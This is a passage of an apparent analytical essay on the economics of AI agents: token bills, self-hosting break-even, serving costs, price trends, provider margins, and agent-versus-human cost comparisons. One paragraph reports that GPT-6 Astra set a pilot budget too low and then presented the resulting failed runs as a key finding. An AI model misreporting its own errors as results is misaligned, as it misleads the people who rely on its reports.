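Pike's startup found that its coding agents were costing $10,000 a week, and within a couple of days it cut the bill substantially while keeping most of its pace. One cause was that agents ran the unit tests in a mode that printed every detail, when they needed only the word "success". Changing that setting keeps the extra text out of the context. Trimming a history afterwards saves less because of the cache problem and the risk of deleting something useful, and this change avoids both.

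Another cause was a cloud harness that submitted unfinished work about ten times as often as people's own sessions. Each submission set off automatic tests and further model calls to check the code. Counting only the main agent's tokens would leave out most of that expense.

Telling a model to be brief is riskier. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on the hardest maths problems fell sharply when prompts imposed a token budget or demanded terse notes. The paper's own method instead gives the model short notes distilled from earlier solutions. The table shows the effect of this method on 1,000 competitive programming problems.

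| Model | Change in cost | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy with notes |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −14.8% | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | −6.0% | 63.6% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6.3% | 22.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +4.8% | 54.2% | 58.3% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, the notes raised the cost per attempt but lowered the cost per correct answer by about 3%. These figures are for single answers. In a long session, the model would reread the notes at every turn, adding to the cost, but notes that prevented even a few wasted turns would save more than they do on a single answer.

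Adding more agents is rarely a good use of a limited token budget. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) compared agents that read and debated each other's answers with copies that worked separately and then voted. Under the same token limit, voting did at least as well in 93% of 980 settings, because tokens used to read other agents' messages were not available for reasoning. The tests used short reasoning questions, and separate agents may be more useful for coding work that divides into independent parts.

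### Running an open-weight model on one's own hardware

Open-weight models are free to download, but the customer has to pay for the computers that run them. Fortune (2026) reports that running them is often still cheaper than using the most advanced commercial models. Whether they are cheaper depends largely on utilisation, the share of the hardware's capacity in use, because a rented server costs the same when idle.

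Suppose the hardware costs $W$ per hour and can run $N$ tasks at once, each task takes $t$ hours, and a metered service would charge $m$ for the same task. Running the model oneself is cheaper when utilisation exceeds

$$u = \frac{W\,t}{N\,m}$$

Zhou and colleagues' measurements provide most of the numbers for this estimate. GLM-4.7's GPU-hours and running times imply that it used eight GPUs, which cost $16 an hour at $2 each. A task took 41.6 minutes on average, and up to 30 ran at once. If the metered service charged $1.41 per task, as Ergo did on Amazon's tests, the break-even point would be 26% of capacity, or about eight tasks running around the clock.

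A team that fills all 30 places for 40 hours a week and leaves the server idle the rest of the time uses 24% of its capacity, so it would pay slightly more than the metered price. Each task would cost 37 cents at full capacity and $11 if the server ran only one task at a time.

These figures combine two models and two sets of tasks, so they are only a rough guide. They also leave out the cost of the staff who keep the server running. The break-even point depends as much on the metered price as on the hardware. If that price halved, the break-even point would double to 52%. A company that commits to a server for a year is assuming that prices won't fall far in that time.

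Ergo would be harder to host than GLM-4.7. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, three times as many, so its weights take up three times as much memory at the same precision. Amazon also optimised it for its own chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it is unclear how easy the model will be to run elsewhere at first.

A small model may need only one GPU, so it is easier to keep its hardware in use. A company with GPUs idle overnight can run the first stage of a cascade on them for little more than the cost of electricity, and pay metered prices only for the tasks the small model fails.

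## Cheaper chips, cheaper serving and the price of tokens

A provider is in the same position as a team that hosts its own model. It pays for chips by the hour, busy or idle, and its cost per token depends on how many tokens it gets out of them. If a chip costs $W$ dollars per hour and produces $T$ tokens per second, a million tokens cost

$$\frac{10^6\,W}{3600\,T}$$

A cheaper chip lowers $W$. Better software, more memory and more users per chip all raise $T$, and long contexts reduce it.

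### What an agent's turn uses

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the cost of serving a model, using the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips.

At the chips' rated arithmetic speed, processing 8,000 tokens of new context takes about one millisecond of the whole rack's time.

Writing output depends on memory speed instead. For each token, the rack reads 500 gigabytes of weights, which all users in the batch share, and each user's stored keys and values. The keys and values take about 35 kilobytes per token of context, or 0.28 gigabytes for a context of 8,000 tokens and 3.5 gigabytes for 100,000.

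Epoch AI compared its model with 111 real test runs and concluded that chips reach about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. In *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 cost a large cloud company that owns it $1.86 an hour in July 2026, or $134 an hour for the rack.

The table combines these figures into the cost of generating a million output tokens. It leaves out the cost of processing new input and some fixed delays.

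| Users sharing the rack | 8,000 tokens of context each | 100,000 tokens of context each |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 100 | $1.14 | $1.83 |
| 1,000 | $0.17 | $0.86 |
| 3,000 | $0.10 | $0.79 |

Serving 3,000 users instead of 100 cuts the cost by 92% when contexts are short, but only by 57% when they are long. With 1,000 users and long contexts, 88% of what the rack reads is the users' own histories. This is one reason for providers to charge for cached input at all. Caching saves them the arithmetic, but the chips still read the history for every token the model writes.

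Larger batches also make each user wait longer. With 100,000 tokens of context per user, each user would get about 43 tokens per second in a batch of 1,000 users and about 16 in a batch of 3,000. Epoch AI assumes that the slowest speed customers accept is 35 tokens per second.

The server also has to fit the agents' histories in its fast memory. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, replayed 393 recorded Claude Code sessions on different chips for SemiAnalysis. When running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, a server with eight B300 chips could hold about 43 million tokens of history, and one with B200 chips about 22 million. The B300 has only 50% more memory, but the model's weights take up the same space on both servers, so the space left for histories nearly doubles. At about 112,000 tokens per session, the B300 server has room for roughly 380 agents, compared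 with roughly 200 on the B200 server.

When the fast memory is full, the server can move histories to ordinary memory or discard them and reprocess them later. In one test, moving them gave 82% more output than reprocessing them.

Providers have two other ways to raise $T$ without buying chips. A server can process one user's input while it generates another's output, because the two tasks strain different parts of the chip. It can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single reading of the weights. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding raises overall output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

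Some software changes speed up output for some users by making others wait longer. When developers of the SGLang serving software forced rounds of writing between rounds of input processing, output on the AgentX sessions rose by 141%, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

### The serving cost of a session

With both techniques, Epoch AI estimates that the rack could write 400,000 tokens per second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. That comes to

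$$\frac{10^6 \times \$134}{3600 \times 400{,}000} \approx \$0.09$$

per million output tokens, including the eight million input tokens that go with them.

Measured costs are higher. SemiAnalysis puts DeepSeek V4 Pro on the newer GB300 rack at 5.5 to 9.8 cents per million tokens for requests of the same shape, counting input and output together. That is 50 to 88 cents per million output tokens, five to ten times Epoch AI's estimate of nine cents. DeepSeek's model uses about 50% more parameters per token, which explains only part of the gap. Epoch AI also had to extrapolate, because the largest Kimi tests in its data used far fewer chips than a full rack. Its estimate is best read as a cost that a well-run rack might approach.

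Agent sessions cost less per token than this because nearly all of their tokens come from the cache. For the same model and rack, SemiAnalysis reports 0.6 to 1.6 cents per million tokens on agent traffic. The hundred-turn session from earlier sections contains 11.95 million tokens, so serving it would cost between 7 and 19 cents. SemiAnalysis's traffic is similar enough to the example session to compare. The median AgentX request has 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, while the session averages 119,000 and 500 per turn.

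At list prices, the same session costs $16.91 on GPT-6 Astra and about 72 cents on Amazon's Ergo, which has fewer parameters than DeepSeek's model. But the benchmark keeps its chips busy the whole time, while a provider with enough spare capacity for the afternoon peak might use half of what it pays for. That would double the serving cost to between 14 and 38 cents, still far below GPT-6 Astra's price, which includes an unknown margin.

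Faster output for each user costs more per token. In another set of measurements on the GB300, SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 0.9 cents per million tokens with about 530 users and 17.9 cents with one, twenty times as much. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists four chips with results for this model on agent traffic, and none of them could generate 200 tokens per second for each user at any price. A robot that stands still while it waits for the model would benefit most from such speeds.

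Newer chips usually cost more per hour but make up for it with a higher $T$. SemiAnalysis puts the B300 at $2.26 an hour and the H100, the standard chip of 2023, at $1.17. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 did 12 times as much work per dollar on one Qwen model, so each B300 must have done about 23 times as much work per hour. Part of that gain comes from a four-bit number format, which shrinks the weights. Nvidia's next generation costs $3.61 an hour, so it has to produce at least 56% more tokens per hour than a GB300 before tokens get cheaper. OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, costs $1.47 an hour.

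### Old abilities get cheaper, the best model doesn't

The price of a fixed level of AI ability often falls while the price of the best model on sale rises, so people can disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper or more expensive and both be right.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tried to separate cheap models from expensive ones. Du collected 62 dated prices for input tokens from 2020 to 2026, sorted most of them into three tiers, and fitted a steady exponential decline to each:

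$$P(t) = P_0\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

The half-life, the time the price takes to halve, is $\ln 2/\lambda$. The last column shows how much of the price variation the curve accounts for.

| Tier | Number of prices | Half-life in years | Variation explained |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Economy | 23 | 1.10 | 19% |
| Mid | 25 | 1.55 | 31% |
| Flagship | 12 | 3.59 | 3% |

Du compares these half-lives with Moore's law, under which the price of computing halves about every two years, and concludes that the prices of cheap and mid-priced models are falling faster than that, while flagship prices don't halve at any regular rate. The finding about flagships looks sound. The half-lives are less reliable, because each is based on about two dozen prices, most of which aren't close to the fitted curve.

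Du also classifies GPT-4 inconsistently. Du defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens and gives GPT-4 as an example, but then uses GPT-4, at $30, as the starting point of the decline in the middle tier. Moving a model like that to another tier can change a half-life considerably. And if models are sorted by price, a flagship that becomes cheap no longer counts as a flagship, which hides some of the decline.

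Du also attributes almost all of the fall in costs to better software and model design, and a slightly negative share to GPUs. That is hard to reconcile with a chip that does 12 times as much work per dollar as its predecessor from three years earlier. Du's software share is a residual, the part of the fall that the measured causes don't explain, so it may include hardware gains that don't show up in the price of a chip.

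A later series, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), holds ability constant by tracking the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. On average, the cost of a fixed score fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

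By coincidence, prices in Du's economy tier also fell by 47%, but over a year. The two figures measure different things. A ten-cent model in 2026 can do much more than a ten-cent model could two years earlier, and list prices don't reflect that improvement.

Roodman and Bye find that the decline is fastest, at 66% a quarter, just after a model first reaches a score, and slows to 32% two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until others catch up. Du gives the example of DeepSeek, which released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025 at 55 cents per million input tokens, while OpenAI was charging $15 for o1.

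Neither study measured long agent tasks. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post from the data company CatalystNeuro, comes closer because it uses Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task. It estimates that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. Epoch AI previously estimated declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of ability chosen, so any single rate deserves caution. All of these series count only the cost of using the model. If a person has to check each result, that part of the cost per success doesn't fall.

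The price of OpenAI's best or most expensive model has risen and fallen with no clear trend. Du lists $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023, $5 for GPT-4o in May 2024 and $75 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that in 2026 OpenAI raised the input price from $4 for GPT-5.6 Sol to $10 for GPT-6 Astra, and raised output and cached input prices by the same factor. The input price then fell to $8 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers who always move to the newest model therefore can't count on their price per token falling 13-fold a year, or falling at all. Those who keep giving agents the same kind of task can move to cheaper models as these catch up.

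### More chips, and still not enough

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI, the rate was about sixfold in 2023, during a surge that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

In November Epoch AI published a second estimate, this time of how many agents the world's chips could run. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* counts all the chips sold so far, not only each quarter's. Their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, while their capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. Capacity grew faster because Li's index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), also counts memory and the connections between chips, which long contexts need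 most and which improved a lot in the newer chips.

The simplest explanation for why subscribers still run into quotas, and why OpenAI could raise its price, is that use has grown even faster than capacity. Epoch AI's May report estimates that the number of tokens providers process is growing about 10-fold a year. If that continued while capacity grew 4.6-fold, demand would double relative to capacity within a year. The comparison is rough, because a token from a tiny search model counts the same as one from a frontier model. Use inside OpenAI is growing faster still. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values researchers' usage at API prices, so a lower list price would make this growth look smaller.

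The same chips also produce far less when contexts are long. Epoch AI calculates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 if every request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million with 128,000. If all the software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The calculation overstates the drop from 20 billion to 500 million for agents, because it assumes that every request is a single turn and that the chips process all 128,000 tokens from scratch, whereas a coding agent reads most of them from the cache.

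The companies whose quotas people complain about get only part of this capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that such labs use less than half of the total, though it expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a larger share. The labs also use some of their computing for work other than serving customers. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to neither serving nor training runs, so it probably went to research and experiments.

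A provider that runs short of chips can't quickly get more. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) names high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in chip production, and the same component limits how many agents fit on a server. In the meantime, the provider has to ration tokens by raising the price for metered customers and setting quotas for subscribers, whose fee stays the same. Cheaper serving doesn't have to lower prices as long as customers want more tokens than the chips can produce, because a provider that finds a way to serve twice as many can sell them at the old price.

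### Do cheaper tokens raise total spending?

In the nineteenth century the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Several writers, including CatalystNeuro, expect token use to rise in the same way as tokens get cheaper. 草薙 (2026), in *「トークン単価は8割下がった。なのに請求額は増えた」* ("Token prices fell 80%, yet bills rose"), says bills rose because developers stop economising once a call costs next to nothing. 草薙 works for Postman, which sells tools for managing such calls.

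After an 80% price cut, spending rises only if use grows more than fivefold. A 10-fold increase in tokens would double spending, so the figures are compatible with the claim. But 草薙's evidence for rising bills is a market survey from mid-2025, before most of the price fall that is supposed to have led to them.

Anthropic's revenue is better evidence that spending has risen. It grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which draws on a securities filing. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled over the same period, which suggests that Anthropic's growth did not come only at its rivals' expense.

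It is much less certain whether lower prices caused the increase. Models also became able to finish tasks they couldn't before, and customers who started using agents for that reason might have paid the old price. OpenAI's researchers doubled their use every month without a price cut close to that size. Isolating the effect of price would require an experiment that changes the price for some customers while keeping the models the same, and no such experiment has appeared.

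The hundred-turn session costs $16.91 on GPT-6 Astra and $8.85 on GPT-6.2 Astra, so an individual customer's bill rises only if they run more than 1.9 times as many sessions. Someone who keeps running one every night will pay less. A team that had been limiting its sessions because of the price could easily pay more in total, though it would pay less for each session.

### Do today's prices cover the costs?

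If companies were selling tokens below cost, agent users would have to expect higher prices later. The accounts partly show whether Anthropic is doing this, but they show hardly anything about whether OpenAI is.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 59% of its revenue. Revenue exceeded this spending by about $7 billion even though the spending includes research and training, so Anthropic's prices appear to cover the computing cost of serving customers on average. Part of that $7 billion may go to other companies, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through partners as revenue, as Axios noted in October 2026.

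Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit the quarter before. It mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. When capacity is scarce, the last chips a company rents can cost much more than its average chip, so a token price that covers the average cost may not cover theirs. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes and had little to do with tokens.

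OpenAI's results look much worse. It reportedly took in $10 billion in the same quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its costs were therefore about $21 billion, but the total doesn't show how much went to serving and how much to research and everything else. The loss would be the same if serving cost $4 billion, in which case OpenAI sold its tokens for two and a half times what they cost to produce, or $12 billion, in which case it sold them at a loss. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for GPT models after serving costs.

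Company totals also mix metered customers with subscribers, and light users with people who run agents all night, so an average margin can't show whether flat plans cover the cost of long agent sessions. A subscriber on a $200 plan whose agents use $2,000 of service at list prices may cost the provider $1,500 or $150, and neither company publishes figures that would show which.

Training costs are harder to set aside than this split suggests. A company that stopped training could keep selling its existing models for a while, but if the price of their abilities falls as fast as Roodman and Bye found, its tokens would soon be worth a fraction of their current price. To keep charging $8 or $10 per million tokens, providers have to keep paying for new models, so over time customers or investors have to cover that cost too. Serving costs set only the lowest price a provider can afford to charge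 for a model it has already built.

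## What organisations spend, and when an agent is cheaper than a person

Organisations that use AI spend from a few dollars a month per employee to thousands of dollars a day. Even a large bill can save money if paying a person to do the same work would have cost more.

### What different users spend

Few organisations publish their bills, and those that do measure different things. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses list prices to value the tokens that the company's research staff use. Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, an opinion piece written with the businessman Joe Mohen, estimates what a typical office worker uses. For software developers, El-Ramly quotes usage data from Anthropic and a survey by the research firm Gartner. Requesty, which sells a gateway that routes requests to different models, reports an average for its own customers. The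 GitHub figure comes from the engineer who did most of the rewrite of the software behind its Copilot agent, as reported in Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026).

| User | Reported spending | Roughly per month | Basis |
| --- | ---: | ---: | --- |
| Office worker asking 30 questions a day | $6 a month | $6 | Cohen's estimate |
| Active user of Requesty's gateway | $92 a month | $92 | Requesty's own customers |
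| Developer using Claude Code | $13 per active day | $150–250 | Anthropic's usage data |
| Developer at nearly a quarter of surveyed companies | $200–500 a month | $200–500 | Gartner's survey |
| GitHub's rewrite, whole project | $120,000 in 3.5 months | $34,000 | The engineer's figure |
| Pike's startup, whole team | $10,000 a week | $43,000 | The startup's bills |
| OpenAI's median researcher | $2,400 a day | $50,000 | Internal use at list prices |

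The monthly figure for OpenAI assumes 21 working days and covers one person, while the two rows above it cover a project and a company. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. If Epoch AI's guess about its margins is right, serving those tokens costs OpenAI about half the list price. But when chips are scarce, OpenAI could have sold the same capacity to customers, so the list price may be closer to the real cost.

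OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put their median usage at just over $600 a day in mid-August, about four times the figure two months earlier. That fits the monthly doubling that Emberson estimated. One researcher in ten was already using more than $7,000 a day in August, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 a day in the November data. Other departments started later or grew more slowly. According to OpenAI, median output tokens per active user rose 56-fold in research between November 2025 and June 2026, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal team.

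Employees of a company that makes models are a poor guide to what others spend, because they don't have to worry about the price. Pike quotes a joke by Peter Steinberger, creator of the agent OpenClaw, that tokens were the main constraint on his work until he joined OpenAI.

Requesty's $92 figure has the opposite weakness. It covers only the requests that Requesty's customers send through its gateway, so it excludes anything they do on a ChatGPT or Claude subscription.

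The two projects in the table show how hard it is to tell from the size of a bill whether the money was well spent. Pike says that $10,000 a week is enough to hire a pretty good engineer. GitHub spent a similar amount per month and got more than 800,000 lines of new code. The engineer's three and a half months of work, at $60 an hour, added about $36,000 to the token bill. This brought the total to around $156,000, or what one engineer costs in 15 months. The engineer estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two, and even a team of two would have cost $250,000 in a year. This comparison leaves out the time of the colleagues who helped and relies on the engineer's own estimate, which favours the project, but the gap between the two costs is wide.

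### The break-even with a person

Suppose an agent makes one attempt at a task, a person reviews the result, and if it isn't good enough a person does the task from scratch. Let $c$ be the cost of the tokens, $h$ the cost of the review, $p$ the probability of success and $H$ the cost of a person doing the whole task. The agent is worth trying when

$$c + h + (1-p)\,H < H$$

which simplifies to

$$c + h < p\,H$$

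The rule works like the one for a cascade of two models, with a person in place of the large model.

Take a task that costs $150, which is two and a half hours of work at $60 an hour. The attempt uses $12 of tokens, somewhere between the price of the hundred-turn session on GPT-6.2 Astra and on GPT-6 Astra, and the review takes 25 minutes and costs $25. For the success rate, OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. The expected cost is then

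$$\$12 + \$25 + 0.54 \times \$150 = \$118$$

The agent saves $32 on average, even though it fails more than half the time. It breaks even at a success rate of $37/$150, or about 25%.

If the tokens were free, the expected cost would fall only from $118 to $106. Raising the success rate by eight percentage points would save as much. Trying the agent would still save money until the tokens cost $44, almost four times their current cost.

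The success rate varies a lot between kinds of work. The next table uses three more of OpenAI's success rates and keeps the other costs fixed.

| Tasks | Success rate | Expected cost | Saving |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Two to four hours, March 2026 | 23% | $152.50 | −$2.50 |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% | $149.50 | $0.50 |
| Two to four hours, October 2026 | 46% | $118.00 | $32.00 |
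| Monitoring training runs | 79% | $68.50 | $81.50 |

On these assumptions, trying an agent on a research task of this length went from slightly unprofitable to clearly worthwhile in seven months, with no change in token prices. The rows for code and monitoring may cover tasks of other lengths, so they show only how much the type of work matters.

The 46% is probably higher than an average company would see. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and they have a lot of practice judging what agents can do. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. If it did the same in November, vague tasks are under-represented.

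The $12 per attempt may be too low for work like OpenAI's. In August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 agent-hours per researcher per day. A tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 a day and another 40% more than $600, so the average was at least $940 per researcher, or about $38 per agent-hour at list prices. At that rate, $12 buys less than 20 minutes of agent time. An hour-long attempt would cost at least $38, and at $38 it would still barely be worth the cost with a 46% success rate.

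Token costs matter less when wages are higher. For someone who costs $150 an hour, the same task costs $375 and the review costs $62.50, so the agent breaks even at 20% instead of 25%.

A second attempt costs another $37 and, like the first, is worth making only if it would succeed more than 25% of the time. Tasks that have already failed once are harder than average.

### Results that need repair

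The calculation treats a failed attempt as worthless. In practice, a person can often fix a flawed draft faster than they could start over. If the repair costs a share $r$ of the original task, the expected cost becomes

$$c + h + (1-p)\,r\,H$$

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders held the results to the standards Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected any of those results or sent them back for revision if a person had submitted them.

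Newer models did better in November, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

Under the simple rule with $p = 0$, the organisation pays $37 for the attempt and $150 for the person, $187 in total, and no token price can make the attempt worthwhile. With repair, the answer depends on $r$. If the person needs half the usual time to make the agent's draft acceptable, the task costs $37 + $75 = $112. This is less than the $118 from the earlier example, where the agent succeeds 46% of the time but leaves nothing usable when it fails. At these prices, a draft that always needs work is still worth having if finishing it takes less than about 75% of the time the person would need for the whole task.

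Nobody has published how long Epoch's staff would need to repair the models' work. A model that meets 82% of the criteria may have done less than 82% of the work, because the criteria it missed may be the hard ones. In one example from Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget for a pilot experiment too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Repairing that means rerunning the experiment and rewriting the conclusions, which could easily take most of the original time.

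A reviewer could also miss such a mistake, with the same effect as a weak test in a cascade. If the reviewer in the $150 example overlooks a fifth of the failures, the expected cost falls to $101.80, but using the agent loses money overall if each undetected mistake costs the organisation more than about $446. A wrong figure in an internal memo may never cost that much, but a wrong result in a published study could cost far more.

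Human help during a task also costs money. OpenAI found that over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention from a person. If that person's time costs $60 an hour, each ten-minute intervention adds $10, nearly as much as all the tokens in the example.

Models can do more of Epoch's work than their failure on every task in its test suggests. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks once models can do them keeps the pass rate low. The standard also matters. Two Claude models analysed a data center at the level Epoch would expect from a contractor, so an organisation that would have hired a contractor for that job would count the result as a success.

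OpenAI's 46% and Epoch's zero are compatible because the tasks were different. OpenAI's came from researchers who chose to give them to an agent, while Epoch's included a lot of design and judgement that an organisation might sensibly keep for people. The value an organisation should use for $p$ depends on the kind of work it plans to hand over.

### Cheap, frequent tasks

The comparison changes when the person's time costs very little per task. Suppose a clerk who costs $30 an hour needs one minute to match an invoice with an order, which makes $H$ 50 cents. An agent needs ten turns and succeeds 90% of the time. A simple rule catches the failures because the amounts don't agree. Occasional spot checks cost an average of 5 cents per invoice.

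The first ten turns of the hundred-turn example contain about 252,000 tokens of cached input, 38,000 of cache writes and 5,000 of output. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the tokens for these ten turns cost about 63 cents, which is already more than the clerk costs.

| Who does it | Tokens | Assumed success rate | Expected cost per invoice |
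| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Clerk | | | $0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.63 | 90% | $0.73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.34 | 90% | $0.44 |
| Amazon Ergo | $0.06 | 70% | $0.26 |
| Fable 5.2 with free tokens | $0.00 | 90% | $0.10 |

Free tokens would cut the cost of this task by 86%, compared with 10% for the $150 task. The price cut needed to break even is

$$1 - \frac{p\,H - h}{c}$$

or about 37% for Fable 5.2. To do the job for half of what the clerk costs, Fable's price would have to fall by 76%. If the clerk needed only ten seconds per item and spot checks cost a cent, just breaking even would take a cut of 90%.

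Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) reports a 47% quarterly decline in price. At that rate, the 37% cut would take about two months and the 76% cut about seven, but only for customers who keep switching to the cheapest model that can do the job.

In this example they don't have to wait. Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 isn't appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and Opus already costs slightly less than the clerk. Ergo costs about half as much as the clerk even if it fails three times as often as the Claude models. The success rates in the table are invented, so an organisation would have to measure its own, but when falling back on a person costs only 50 cents, a cheap model can fail often and still save money. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks don't justify the price of Fable 5.2.

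Running the task often also lowers its cost. If a new invoice arrives at least every five minutes and each session starts with the same 20,000 tokens of instructions, those tokens stay in the cache from one invoice to the next. Fable's tokens then cost 43 cents instead of 63, and the price cut needed to break even falls from 37% to 8%.

### From encouraging heavy use to capping it

At the start of 2026, many technology companies wanted their staff to use more AI. Pike recalls that in February the software company StrongDM recommended spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day. Landymore (2026) reports in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* that Meta had made AI use part of its performance reviews, and that in March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, proposed giving engineers tokens worth about half their salary. Some employees competed to use the most AI, with monthly bills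 above $150,000.

By late April, Uber's engineers had used up the company's AI budget for the year, according to a report in The Information that Landymore cites. In June, Pike described a general shift from asking how to use more agents to asking how to get more for the money.

The consulting firm Accenture shows how awkward that shift can be. In July it published guidance advising companies against blanket cuts and against telling employees to use less AI. It recommended sending work to the cheapest suitable model, and said that fewer than 10% of users and workflows account for the vast majority of the bill. On 1 October, Accenture began centrally funding $29 a month per person for Claude and required employees to charge anything above that to a project, according to an internal announcement obtained by 404 Media and described by Cohen. Some employees had been spending $500 to $1,000 a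 month. Accenture says reports of a firm limit on staff access are incorrect.

Employers can make exceptions to their caps for valuable work, unlike providers with their subscriber quotas, but exceptions take time. According to Accenture's own guidance, hundreds of requests to raise individual limits arrive each day in some of its environments.

One reason to ration agents is that few people can guess what their agents cost. Pike adds that wasteful work easily goes unnoticed when agents run in the cloud, and argues that it is better to leave them idle than to have them build things nobody has decided are needed. Another reason is that the break-even formula treats saved time as saved money. A token bill is money the company has to pay, but an hour saved by a salaried employee reduces spending only if the company uses the hour for something else or hires fewer people. An organisation that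 counts every saved hour as $60 will therefore overestimate what its agents save.

Cohen argues that companies should look at the cost of a finished piece of work instead of the number of tokens per employee. In one example, an agency quoted $60,000 for a website, but three employees with no experience built it in three days using a few hundred dollars of tokens. At $60 an hour, their time cost about $4,300, over ten times as much as the tokens, but the total was still less than a tenth of the quote. In another, a company that had planned to hire several marketing staff at about $60,000 each hired one person at a higher salary instead, saving money it would otherwise have spent on salaries. Both examples are successes from the writers' own business, so they show that large savings are possible but not how common they are.

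A flat cap works badly in the $150 example. The $29 runs out after two attempts, and each further attempt it prevents saves $12 of tokens but raises the total cost of the work by $32. The cap would cost the company almost nothing on tasks with a 25% success rate, but it applies to both kinds of task. Charging spending above the cap to a project, as Accenture does, at least makes somebody consider what the work is for. Most employees would never notice the cap, because $29 is nearly five times what Cohen's typical office worker uses.

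Sellers of AI make another argument against caps. OpenAI says that more capable models make more work worth doing, such as fixing a process that used to take too much of a specialist's time. This work would otherwise be left undone, so the cost should be compared with the value of the result, $V$, and using an agent is worthwhile when $c + h < pV$. With the costs and success rate from the example, the result has to be worth more than about $80. Agents therefore make it worthwhile to do work valued between $80 and $150, which didn't justify a person's time. OpenAI profits from this argument, but the argument is sound as long as somebody knows what the result is worth. Otherwise, Pike's warning about unneeded work applies.

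### Will tokens cost more than salaries?

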